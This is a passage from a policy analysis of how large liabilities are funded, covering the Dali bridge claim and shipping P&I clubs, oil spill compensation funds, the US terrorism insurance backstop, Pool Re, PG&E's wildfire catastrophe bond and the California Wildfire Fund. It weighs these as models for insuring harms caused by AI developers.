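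The clubs pay $100 million through the two lowest layers. Hydra, a Bermuda reinsurer they own, also bears up to $107.1 million of each year's losses in the market reinsurance. Even if the Dali claim used all of Hydra's share, the clubs would bear only about 7% of the total. Outside reinsurers, which also cover hurricanes and many other risks besides ships, pay the rest. The claim is therefore better evidence of how much reinsurance a mutual can buy than of how much its members can pay.

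Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that the Dali claim was the first to reach the collective overspill cover, and that about $300 million of that cover is left. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, so the clubs advanced the money themselves, and the reinsurer later agreed to pay. The clubs could do this because they hold $6.8 billion in free reserves, but a new mutual would have no such reserves.

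In its *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026), the insurance broker Gallagher Specialty expects the claim to grow further. If it passes $3.1 billion, the clubs will have to bill their members or use their reserves. Gallagher thinks the clubs could absorb such an overspill, though some more easily than others.

### The shipowner's attempt to limit its liability

The Dali's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million under an 1851 law. The law limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus any freight payments due. Mondaq's *Without Limits?* explains that the limit applies only if the loss occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means that the owner was not personally at fault and did not know of the problem. gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached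 in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* reports that total economic damage may exceed $5 billion. If so, the limit would have left victims with less than 1% of their losses.

A trial on the limit was due to begin on June 1, 2026, but the companies settled the largest claims first. The federal government received about $102 million, none of it for rebuilding the bridge. The bridge's insurer settled for $350 million, the same amount it had paid Maryland after the collapse. The ship companies almost certainly paid the insurer, because insurers normally recover such money from whoever caused the damage, although The Maritime Executive reported the reverse in its headline, *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali's Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts*.

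Maryland settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026, more than fifty times the limit the companies had sought. The victims' families settled later that month on undisclosed terms. The judge then postponed the trial, as Riviera reported, so no court has decided whether the limit applied.

The companies had good reason to avoid a trial, because if they had lost, the claims could have exceeded the reinsurance limit. In the week Maryland finalized its settlement, federal prosecutors unsealed criminal charges alleging that Synergy had knowingly operated the ship with unsafe modifications. If prosecutors proved this, Synergy would have had trouble claiming it did not know of the problem.

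Maryland considered the companies' insurance limits before it settled, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The insurance tower therefore probably influenced the size of the settlement as well as paying for it. A new bridge will cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, so Maryland's $2.25 billion would cover about half.

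The state also plans to pursue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries. WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reports that Maryland will keep the first $50 million it recovers and split the rest equally with the ship companies. The ship companies have also sued Hyundai themselves. A judge dismissed their suit, and they have appealed. Channelling all liability to one party, as US nuclear law does, would spare victims this kind of litigation.

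Some people who lost money will get nothing from the ship companies because, in August 2026, the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses, including those of longshoremen, exporters and sugar firms. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, explains that the judge followed a 1927 Supreme Court ruling that such claimants must have an ownership interest in the damaged property. An AI failure could also cost many businesses money without damaging anything they own, and even many layers of funding would not help them if the law gave them no claim.

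### Oil spills: billing the companies that receive the oil

Oil spills have a separate system, and the clubs' overspill calls do not cover them. Under international treaties, a tanker's owner is liable for a spill whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit based on the size of the ship. The owner's club normally pays this part. Above that limit, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay up to a second limit, using levies on companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea in member countries.

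A spill rarely hurts these companies' ability to pay, because most of them have no connection to the ship that caused it. The levy is therefore more dependable than an assessment on a few firms that might all lose customers after the same accident.

The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and the Prestige off Galicia in November 2002. In both cases, the fund expected valid claims to exceed the second limit, so it initially paid each claimant only part of what it owed them, much as US nuclear law would require.

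After the Erika spill, the French government and the oil company Total agreed to be paid after other claimants, and the fund was eventually able to pay those claimants in full. Losses from the Prestige spill were far above the limit, and Spanish courts were still settling the amount of damages 16 years later.

Governments responded mainly by making more compensation available. A working paper submitted to the IOPC Funds before a conference in 2003 listed three subjects that might justify changing the treaties: the amount of compensation, the test for a shipowner's right to limit its liability, and the channelling of liability to one party. It suggested that if the conference raised the amount, the other two might not be worth reopening. The conference created a supplementary fund, also paid for by oil receivers, for countries that chose to join. The fund made victims more likely to receive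 full compensation but gave tanker owners no new reason to be careful.

### Would the same thing work for five AI developers?

Afroze proposes mutual pools for AI modelled on the shipping clubs. A group of about five leading developers would lack several of the features that make the clubs work.

The most obvious is a large number of members. Suppose each member of a mutual has a 5% chance per year of causing a loss of 100, and the members share all losses equally. Each pays an average of 5 a year, however many members there are. But the amount by which the bill varies from year to year, measured by its standard deviation, is

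σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation for a member on its own (21.8 here), n is the number of members, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' losses.

| Members | Standard deviation if losses are independent | Standard deviation if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 16.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 15.4 |

A mutual club with 1,000 members whose losses are independent turns a rare, ruinous bill into a fairly steady yearly cost for each member. In a club of five, that cost would still swing widely from year to year. If members' losses are correlated, sharing them helps much less, and growing from five members to 1,000 would barely reduce the swings.

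Shipping accidents are mostly independent, since one ship hitting a bridge doesn't make another more likely to. Reinsurers have been more cautious about losses that could strike many ships at once. In 2022 they introduced yearly limits on what they would pay in the upper layers for malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, although the clubs agreed to share any shortfall. In March 2026, reinsurers withdrew some war cover in the Persian Gulf, and several clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling policies that depended on it. The clubs' main mutual cover continued (Schuler 2026, *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit*). An AI mutual might be set up mainly to cover correlated losses, so reinsurers could be just as cautious about its ordinary business.

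One advantage of a small group is that each member would have more reason than a typical shipowner to take care and to watch the others. Afroze argues that mutual clubs avoid moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance can cause, because everyone pays when a member has a large loss. But in a very large mutual, as with the reactor owners' assessments, each member bears too little of its own losses for this to have much effect. One of five equal members, by contrast, would pay a fifth of its own losses and a fifth of everyone else's.

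Developers would also lack a history of frequent, moderate losses. The shipping pool paid a little over $300 million in 2025/26, below its eight-year average. Claims like these show the clubs which ships are expensive to insure and give members practice in paying one another's bills. But even after about 170 years of shipping claims, the clubs had little evidence for pricing their highest layers until the Dali provided a benchmark. *P&I reinsurance rates expected to increase further heading into 27/28 renewals* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) quotes Gallagher's analysts as saying that the cost of capacity had largely driven those prices until then.

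It is less clear whether developers' risks are comparable. Clubs can divide a bill by tonnage and adjust it for the type of ship. Developers could use revenue or computing power instead, but nobody has the claims data to show how well either tracks the harm a developer might cause. Developers build similar systems, which might make it easier to agree on equal shares. But the more alike the systems are, the more likely one flaw is to cause correlated losses at several firms.

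Developers could set up mutual inspection. Shipping clubs require members to meet safety standards and can charge more or refuse cover if they don't. These checks don't catch every fault. Investigators traced the Dali's first blackout to a single loose wire and concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable. AI developers would also be reluctant to show their systems to rivals, so they would probably need independent inspectors who kept what they saw confidential. Afroze thinks a mutual would need an exemption from antitrust law because it would involve competitors agreeing on prices and safety standards.

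## Terrorism: a state backstop after insurers withdrew

Before September 11, 2001, commercial insurance in the United States normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Webel's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025) puts this at about four times the combined property insurance losses from the other 19 of the 20 largest terrorist attacks.

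Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks. They and the insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, and the cover was largely unavailable for most of 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. Airlines lost much of their war and terrorism cover within days of the attacks, and governments provided replacement cover.

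The shortage also affected people who weren't especially worried about an attack, because lenders often refuse to finance a building without insurance. Congress warned that the shortage could delay construction and property sales and push up rents. How much harm it did in 2002 is less clear, because the economy was already weak.

Insurers could not exclude terrorism from workers' compensation because state laws require those policies to cover it. An insurer that wanted to avoid the risk had to turn employers away.

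### How the federal program works

In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and in return the Treasury promises to reimburse part of their losses after a large attack. Insurers can set the price, and most customers can decline the cover.

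The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this reinsurance and has no fund set aside to pay for it. If it ever has to pay, it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. These are the rules for 2026:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism that caused at least $5 million in insurance losses |
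| Program trigger | Insured losses from certified attacks that year exceed $200 million |
| Insurer deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year |
| Federal share | The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Annual cap | Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above $100 billion |
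| Recoupment | The Treasury must recover 140% of some or all of its payments if insurers themselves paid less than $58.7 billion |

For an insurer with losses Lᵢ and eligible premiums Pᵢ, the federal payment is

0.8 × max(Lᵢ − 0.2Pᵢ, 0).

Suppose an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, shared equally by ten insurers that each collected $10 billion in eligible premiums. Each loses $3 billion and has a deductible of $2 billion. The Treasury pays 80% of the remaining $1 billion, or $800 million per insurer. In total, the insurers pay $22 billion and the Treasury pays $8 billion.

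The Treasury then has to get its money back. If L is the total insured loss, up to the cap, and R is the part that insurers paid themselves, the compulsory surcharge in billions of dollars is

1.4 × max(min(L, 58.7) − R, 0).

In this example, the surcharge would total 1.4 × (30 − 22), or $11.2 billion. The Treasury would collect $3.2 billion more than it paid, ignoring interest. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so the surcharge would equal about 3.4% of one year's premiums. For an attack in 2026, the Treasury would have until September 2029 to collect it.

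The results are quite different for larger attacks on the same ten insurers.

| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays at first | Nobody pays | Compulsory surcharge | Treasury's final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $22 billion | $8 billion | 0 | $11.2 billion | Gains $3.2 billion |
| $90 billion | $34 billion | $56 billion | 0 | $34.6 billion | Loses $21.4 billion |
| $130 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $30 billion | $31.8 billion | Loses $32.2 billion |

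The Treasury could choose to recover more than the compulsory amount, but the additional surcharge cannot exceed 3% of premiums.

For a medium-sized loss, the state acts mostly as a lender. The Treasury pays quickly, then collects from commercial policyholders over the next few years, including those who declined terrorism cover. This is a retrospective assessment on most of American business. Under Price-Anderson, reactor owners pay first, so victims of a nuclear accident might wait years for money that victims of terrorism could receive much sooner.

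Because the Treasury bases the surcharge on what it has already paid, it also avoids the difficult task of estimating how likely an attack is, which an insurer charging in advance has to do.

### A layer with no fixed attachment point

The Treasury's layer starts to pay at a different point for each insurer, unlike the layers in the nuclear and shipping towers, which start at a known size of loss. The federal share of a loss therefore depends on how widely the loss is spread among insurers.

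A loss of $59 billion, about the size of the loss from September 11, would cost the ten insurers in the example $27.8 billion and the Treasury $31.2 billion. If every eligible insurer shared the same loss in proportion to its premiums, the Treasury would pay nothing, because their deductibles total about $65 billion. Webel considers it nearly impossible for an attack to affect every insurer, so federal payments would probably begin at losses well below $65 billion.

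Insurers' share of losses has grown a great deal since the program began. In 2003, an insurer's deductible was 7% of its premiums, and the Treasury paid 90% of the losses above it. Congress raised the deductible to 20% by 2007 and cut the federal share to 80% by 2020. Deductibles also rise automatically as premiums grow. The federal layer is also shrinking at the top in real terms, because the $100 billion cap has not changed since 2002. It would be nearly $180 billion if Congress had adjusted it for inflation.

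### Attacks that insurers can still exclude

Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons are probably the most likely to cause enormous losses, but most policies with terrorism cover would not pay for such an attack. The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. Most commercial policies exclude damage from these causes even when it is accidental, so insurers can exclude it from terrorism cover too. Workers' compensation is the main exception.

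Webel quotes a 2008 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found insurers "generally remain unwilling" to cover these attacks because the risk was so uncertain and the losses could be catastrophic. Insurers had free federal reinsurance by then, but they still had to pay their deductibles and 15% of losses above them. Congress has considered special treatment for these weapons several times but has not enacted it.

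A backstop that reimburses private insurers covers only the losses their policies cover. A similar government backstop for AI would do little for victims whose losses insurers' policies excluded. Governments could require insurers to cover those losses, as state laws do for workers' compensation, but some insurers might then leave the market.

Even a very destructive attack may not be certified. The people behind it must have meant to coerce the civilian population or influence the US government, and the Treasury secretary must conclude that it caused damage in the United States, with limited exceptions for aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions. These conditions could be hard to establish after a cyberattack by an unknown group. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that cyber-liability policies can qualify for the backstop, but the attack must still meet the same conditions.

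### Britain charges in advance

Reinsurers had also withdrawn terrorism cover in Britain after Irish Republican Army bombings in London. In 1993, the government and the insurance industry set up Pool Re, a government-backed mutual reinsurer for terrorism.

Britain's Pool Re charges insurers for its cover and builds up a fund before an attack, while the American program collects only after one, if at all. The British approach makes the state less likely to have to find all the money at once, and it makes buyers of terrorism insurance pay for the government's backing.

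Pool Re has also moved some of its risk to investors. In 2019 it sponsored a catastrophe bond through a vehicle called Baltic PCC, and it has returned to investors since. In a layered arrangement like Pool Re's, a bond can reduce the losses that reach the mutual's own fund or the state. The bond sales show that some private investors will take on terrorism risk, at least in limited amounts and with a government behind the wider system.

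A fund built from premiums would have covered only a small part of the US Treasury's costs after a large attack. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, excluding those that companies own to insure themselves, earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025. If the Treasury had charged a tenth of this for its reinsurance, it would now have $6.4 billion, before interest. The $90 billion attack in the example would require an initial federal payment of $56 billion. Raising that amount from premiums alone would have taken 87% of what those insurers earned for terrorism cover over 23 years, a period with no certified attack.

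So the state would still have needed to stand behind the fund. The better argument for charging is that prices could vary with risk, so the owner of a likely target would pay more than the owner of a remote warehouse. A post-attack surcharge can vary by region and type of insurance, but it cannot match risk nearly as precisely. Charging would also give private reinsurers a price to compete with.

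The argument against charging for the backstop is that the right price is hard to set. Terrorist attacks are rare, governments keep much of the relevant information secret, and attackers can change their plans when a target becomes harder to hit. If the price were too high, businesses might drop their terrorism cover, while a price that was too low would still be a subsidy.

### Did free reinsurance keep private money out?

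Cover became widely available and mostly affordable after Congress created the program. The broker Aon told the Treasury that property terrorism prices have since fallen by about 80%, while the share of customers buying cover has risen by about 130%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway as the shock of September 11 faded and insurers rebuilt their capital. Aon sells insurance and reinsurance services, so it has an interest in a healthy market.

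Congress let the program expire for 12 days at the end of 2014. Insurers had already written exclusions that would take effect if it lapsed, and some of those exclusions did take effect. BOMA International (2026), a lobby group for building owners, says that borrowers fell into technical default and that financing slowed. These are a lobby's claims about a very short gap, in which insurers could reasonably expect Congress to act. But the exclusions are good evidence that some insurers did not want to carry the risk without federal help.

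GAO concluded in 2025 that the backstop has helped stabilize the market and that, without any loss-sharing program, insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets.

This does not show that the reinsurance had to be free. A private reinsurer cannot easily sell cover for losses that the Treasury will reimburse at no upfront charge. Private reinsurance for terrorism has grown since 2002, but more slowly than reinsurance for natural catastrophes. The slower growth could be because free federal cover displaced private capital or because terrorism is harder to model than hurricanes.

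The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers (their assets minus their liabilities) roughly doubled after inflation between the start of 2002 and the end of 2024, to $1.08 trillion. But that money also supports all their policies against risks other than terrorism, and a hurricane or an earthquake could use up much of it.

About a quarter of standalone terrorism policies in 2024 fell outside the federal program, which suggests that insurers can sell some terrorism cover without it. But the customers who buy these policies may differ from those who rely on the program, so this is weak evidence about whether insurers would cover everyone else if the program ended.

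Congress has gradually reduced federal support, and the Federal Insurance Office found no market disruption from the changes made in 2015, even as insurers became responsible for more of the losses. Insurers could evidently bear more than they did in 2003, so a state backstop can start large and shrink as private capacity grows. A trade group for mutual insurers warns that much higher deductibles would make terrorism a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers. The group has an interest in keeping deductibles low, but there must be a level at which smaller insurers would leave the market.

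The program probably kept the market open, especially in its first years, and it may also have slowed the growth of private reinsurance. The evidence does not show how much private cover would exist if the Treasury had charged for its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) finds "little apparent success" in developing a long-term private solution, which was one of the program's original purposes.

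### The effect on precautions

Free reinsurance could make insurers less demanding about security, because the Treasury bears most of their losses above the deductible. But insurers could still lose a lot, since the ten companies in the $30 billion example would pay more than two-thirds of the initial loss.

The incentives for policyholders may be weaker. Around 31% of terrorism cover included in broader policies carries no separate charge, so the insurer has no terrorism premium to reduce when an owner installs barriers or hires guards. Where insurers do charge, terrorism accounts for only about 2.6% of the total premium. This may mean that federal support has made the cover too cheap, or that most buildings are unlikely targets.

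Nobody has shown that the program led owners to take fewer precautions. It has never paid a claim, so it has no record of losses to compare between careful and careless owners. Protecting one building can also move an attack to another, so a precaution that looks valuable to the owner may do little for society.

Companies that insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, are a greater concern. In *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*, Warshawsky, who helped develop policy for the program's first renewal as a Treasury official, wants special rules to stop captives from gaming the federal reinsurance.

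A captive could benefit from the deductible formula. Suppose it collects $5 million in eligible premiums from its parent and insures a $500 million building, which gives it a $1 million deductible. If a certified attack destroys the building, the Treasury pays 80% of the other $499 million, or about $399 million. Other companies would pay most of the surcharge to recover that money.

An AI backstop with the same rules might distort behavior more. The owner of an office tower can choose where to build it and how well to protect it, but does not decide whether terrorists attack. An AI developer's own decisions affect whether its systems cause a disaster, so it matters much more that the developer bears a large share of the loss.

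### Reauthorization in late 2026

Congress designed the program to last three years and has extended it four times. It now expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it for seven more years (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

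Both bills would keep the program until 2034 but differ on some thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. It would also require the Treasury to tell the public within 30 days of starting to consider certifying an attack (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate bill contained neither change when its sponsor introduced it in April.

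The two chambers must still agree on one text before the president can sign it. Neither bill would start charging insurers in advance. If Congress delays into 2027, many businesses will buy annual policies that run past the program's expiry date, and insurers may again add exclusions that take effect if the program lapses.

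## Wildfire: a utility's liability bond, its bankruptcy and a shared fund

A wildfire started by a power line resembles an AI accident more closely than a terrorist attack by outsiders does, because the company that owes the damages also runs the equipment and decides how carefully to maintain it. California utilities can owe a great deal because, under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, the state's courts hold them liable for property damage that their equipment causes, even if they were not negligent.

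Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, passed some of this liability to bond investors in August 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than six months later.

### Cal Phoenix Re

PG&E was already exposed to large claims from fires in 2017 when it sponsored a $200 million bond called Cal Phoenix Re. Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)* describes it as the first catastrophe bond to cover only wildfire, and the first to cover a non-insurer's liability to third parties.

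The cover reached PG&E through a chain of companies. Energy Insurance Mutual, a mutual insurer for utilities, insured PG&E through a subsidiary. Tokio Millennium Re reinsured the mutual, and Cal Phoenix Re, a special purpose vehicle in Bermuda, covered Tokio Millennium Re with money it raised from investors.

| Term | Cal Phoenix Re |
|---|---|
| Losses covered | Damage to other people's property from California wildfires caused by PG&E's equipment |
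| Trigger | Indemnity |
| Attachment point | $1.25 billion of losses in a year |
| Exhaustion point | $1.75 billion |
| Bond's share of the layer | $200 million of $500 million |
| Modelled chance of any loss to investors | 1.35% a year |
| Expected loss | 1.01% a year |
| Risk spread | 7.5% |
| Multiple | 7.4 |

If PG&E's covered losses had reached $1.5 billion, halfway up the layer, investors would have lost about $100 million.

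A parametric trigger would have paid faster. But, as Artemis pointed out, instruments that can record where a fire burned and how far it spread cannot easily establish who is liable for it. The bond therefore based its payout on PG&E's actual liability, and it appears to have covered some of the litigation costs as well.

PG&E first offered investors a spread of 6% to 6.5%, then raised it to 7.5%, and still could not increase the bond to the $225 million it wanted. Artemis suggested that the high multiple might compensate investors for unknowns such as litigation risk.

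PG&E paid almost $27 million a year for the $200 million of cover, according to Artemis. That was more than the $15 million a year implied by the 7.5% spread, because the companies in the chain also had to be paid. It was about 13 times the bond's modeled average payout of $2 million a year.

### The Camp Fire

On November 8, 2018, about three months after the bond sale, the Camp Fire burned through the town of Paradise. It was the deadliest wildfire in California's history.

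The bond's price fell before there was any official finding about the cause. PG&E said that if it were found liable, it expected to claim on all of its $1.4 billion of wildfire liability insurance, which included the bond. Artemis reported that brokers soon marked the bond down to bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar. Plenum, an investment manager, expected its catastrophe bond fund to lose about 2% of its value. It stressed to Artemis that the loss reflected only the market's estimate of whether PG&E was responsible, since there was no official proof.

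In May 2019, state investigators concluded that PG&E's transmission lines had caused the fire. Artemis then expected investors to lose the full $200 million.

GlobalCapital's *California wildfire blindsides cat bondholders* (2018) noted that the loss raised the question of how to model and price a risk that was growing so quickly. The modeled chance of any loss to investors was about one in 74 a year. Because PG&E already faced large claims from the previous year's fires, the loss is some evidence that the model relied too much on calmer years, though a single fire cannot prove the estimate wrong.

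### A bankruptcy with the insurance intact

By late January 2019, insurance claims from the Camp Fire had reached $8.4 billion, according to the Sacramento Bee's *Camp Fire losses jump to $8.4 billion, California insurance commissioner says* (2019). Insurers that pay such claims can sue the company that caused the damage, so they could seek to recover most of this amount from PG&E.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $8.4 billion |
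|---|---|---|
| Cal Phoenix Re | $200 million | 2.4% |
| PG&E's whole wildfire liability tower, including the bond | $1.4 billion | 17% |

PG&E's total liabilities were larger than the $8.4 billion in insurance claims, which left out deaths, injuries and uninsured property. PG&E also faced claims from the 2017 fires. The company filed for bankruptcy on January 29, 2019.

A well-designed bond can still make very little difference if it is too small. PG&E's bond did not technically fail, but it covered a layer that ended at $1.75 billion. The fire caused several times that much damage, and PG&E was judgment-proof.

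Unlike many judgment-proof firms, PG&E had a monopoly that would keep earning money. Its customers still needed electricity, so it continued to operate during the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy plan set up a trust to compensate individual victims, and PG&E paid part of what it owed the trust in its own shares.

Paying victims in shares gives them a claim on the company's future profits. This may be the only way a company in this position can offer them more, but it also makes their compensation uncertain. Suppose a plan promises victims 100, half in cash and half in shares valued on the day of the agreement. If the shares fall by 40% before the trust sells them, the victims receive 80. Selling a large holding quickly may also push the price down, while selling it slowly makes victims wait longer for the money to rebuild their homes.

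The arrangement made fire victims part-owners of PG&E, whose power lines had started the fires, so another large fire could have reduced their compensation. Shares in an AI developer would probably be a worse substitute for cash, because its customers could leave after a disaster, while most of PG&E's could not.

### The California Wildfire Fund

In July 2019, California created a fund to keep wildfire liabilities from bankrupting another utility. It covers PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the public body that oversees the fund, puts its original capacity at about $21 billion, or 15 times PG&E's 2018 insurance tower.

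| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's retention | 0 | $1 billion a year | The utility or its insurance |
| Wildfire Fund | $1 billion | When the fund runs out | Shareholders and customers of the three utilities |
| Anything higher | When the fund runs out | None set | The utility, as far as its assets allow |

Shareholders and customers each provide about half of the $21 billion. The utilities paid $7.5 billion at the start and together owe another $300 million a year, which they cannot add to customers' bills. This will bring the shareholders' contribution to $10.5 billion by the end of 2028. Customers pay a surcharge that raises about $900 million a year until 2036. That averages $78 a year for each of the 11.5 million customers, though large businesses presumably pay much more than households.

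The state lent the fund $2 billion in August 2019 so that it could open with money in it, and the fund had repaid the loan by April 2023. PG&E could not join until it left bankruptcy in July 2020, when it paid in about $5 billion.

The Wildfire Fund resembles an industry mutual, but it has only three members and collects much of its money in advance. American reactor owners promise to pay a new set of assessments for each accident, whereas the Wildfire Fund covers many fires from one pot. A fire in one utility's territory can therefore use up the money that protects the other two.

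The members also get very different value from the fund. San Diego Gas & Electric provided 4.3% of the first year's shareholder contributions. If its share has stayed the same, its shareholders have paid about $413 million, and the fund has not yet received a claim for a fire in the company's territory. Southern California Edison's shareholders have paid about $3 billion on the same assumption, and one fire could entitle the company to almost all the money left in the fund.

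### Who pays when the utility was careless

A fund that paid for every fire regardless of the utility's conduct would weaken each utility's incentive to prevent fires. California therefore chose to pay the claims first and examine how the utility had behaved afterwards.

After a fire, the utility applies to the California Public Utilities Commission, its regulator, for a ruling on whether its costs were just and reasonable. If the commission finds that the utility acted prudently, the fund bears the cost. If not, shareholders must repay the fund some or all of the money.

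Victims' claims therefore fall under something close to strict liability, because victims can be paid without proving that the utility was careless. The utility's debt to the fund depends on a test more like negligence. This combination is sensible, at least in principle, because it keeps the stronger incentive to take care that Shavell found under negligence, and victims still receive money when the utility was careful.

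A state safety certificate makes the test easier for a utility to pass. To get one, the utility must meet conditions such as having an approved plan to reduce wildfire risk. The regulator presumes that a utility with a valid certificate acted prudently. If someone raises serious doubt, the utility must prove that it did. A utility without a valid certificate must prove its prudence from the start.

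The law also caps repayment, using a fraction of the equity that shareholders have invested in the utility's network. If the fund pays F, the regulator finds a share s of the cost imprudent, and the cap is K, the utility repays

min( s × F, K ).

If the fund pays 10 and the regulator finds all of it imprudent, a cap of 4 means the utility repays 4 and the fund bears the other 6. The cap does not apply if the utility had no valid certificate or consciously disregarded safety.

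Without the cap, the test could bankrupt the utility, and that would defeat the fund's purpose. But a careless utility pays nothing extra for damage above the cap, which brings back a version of the judgment-proof problem. The certificate helps only if the conditions for getting it actually prevent fires.

The test is also slow. PG&E equipment caused the Kincade Fire in October 2019 and the Dixie Fire in July 2021, but PG&E did not apply for a ruling on either until November 2025. The regulator was due to issue a proposed decision on November 13, 2026, more than seven years after the Kincade Fire, and could extend that deadline by six months. PG&E might have to repay nothing, or everything the fund has paid it, which was $1.13 billion by the end of June 2026. Managers who made the decisions in 2019 may have left long before anyone knows whether those decisions will cost shareholders anything.

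### The Eaton Fire and the 2025 extension

On January 7, 2025, the Eaton Fire broke out in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 structures. The leading theory is that an idle transmission line owned by Southern California Edison became energized and started the fire.

The company disputes its responsibility. It has sued Los Angeles County, a gas company and other agencies, alleging that they could have prevented or greatly reduced most of the harm with due care, according to CBS News' *SoCal Edison pays Eaton Fire victims more than $314 million through compensation*.

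The fund covers the fire despite this dispute, because its trigger does not require a finding on the cause. The fund covers a fire if an official investigation or a court finds that a utility caused it. It also covers a fire if someone alleges that a utility caused it, the utility settles a claim, and a court approves the resulting dismissal of the case. Edison settled a claim in September 2025, and the fund's administrator accepted that the fire qualified.

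A utility can set off the trigger by settling claims, and it would be tempted to do so if nobody checked the settlements. The administrator therefore reviews whether the utility used "reasonable business judgment" in agreeing to them, and the prudence test comes later.

Edison opened a voluntary compensation program in October 2025. By July 29, 2026, it had offered more than $775 million to nearly 5,500 claimants and paid more than $375 million, according to Southern California Edison's *Nine Months In, Interest Continues in SCE's Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program* (2026). People who accept must give up their right to sue. LA Fire Justice, which represents victims in court, says applicants will receive only half of what they are owed, though it competes with the program for clients. In November, Edison extended the claim deadline to December 31, according to its *SCE Extends Wildfire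 Recovery Compensation Program Claim Submission Deadline to Dec. 31* (2026).

Edison's shareholders are well protected at first. Customer-funded insurance covers the first $1 billion of Eaton claims (Hottle, 2026, *SCE's wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims*). Customers also provide half of the fund that covers claims above that amount. The prudence test will largely determine whether shareholders bear much of the cost beyond their fixed contributions.

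It is still unclear whether the fund can pay for the Eaton Fire. About $1.3 billion of its $21 billion capacity has gone or will go to PG&E, which leaves roughly $19.7 billion. Edison's insurance covers the first $1 billion. Edison has settled with two property insurers for an average of 55 cents per dollar of their losses. The table applies that rate to several estimates of what all insurers will lose.

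| Estimate | Insured losses | Insurers recover at 55% | Money left for all other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $7 to $12 billion | $3.9 to $6.6 billion | $14.1 to $16.9 billion |
| Property Claim Services, as reported | $15.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Milliman, including claims costs | $13.7 to $22.8 billion | $7.5 to $12.5 billion | $8.2 to $13.2 billion |

The amount in the last column has to cover uninsured homes, deaths, injuries, smoke damage and public property. Edison's offers so far average about $140,000 per claimant. Settling with 30,000 people at that average would cost about $4.2 billion, which the fund could afford on any of these estimates. But about half of the claims in Edison's program are for smoke, soot or ash, and people who lost homes or relatives will expect far more. Edison also faces about 2,000 lawsuits, with a test trial set for January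 2027. Other insurers may not accept 55 cents.

The fund's chief financial officer has said the Eaton Fire could use up the fund. Its administrator says it is too early to know. By June 30, 2026, the fund had not paid anything for the fire, although it had set aside $295 million and agreed to advance money to Edison so that the company could settle early. Edison expected its payments to pass $1 billion between July and September. In late June the fund held $15.1 billion in cash and investments, so the final size of the claims is more likely to be its first problem than a shortage of cash.

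The state did not wait to find out. In September 2025 it closed the original fund to new fires and created a separate account for fires starting after September 19 of that year, with up to $18 billion:

| Source | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customer surcharges | $9.0 billion | 2036 to 2045 |
| Utilities' yearly payments of $300 million | $5.1 billion | 2029 to 2045 |
| Extra payments from utilities if the account is likely to run out | $3.9 billion | When needed |

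The new account cannot be used to pay for the Eaton Fire, but any money left over from the original fund will go into it. It was empty at the end of June 2026. Its administrator can activate it after another large fire, but it will lapse if this does not happen by the end of 2028. Most of its money would arrive years after such a fire, so the state would have to borrow against that future income. The 2025 law authorized up to $10 billion in bonds, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund*.

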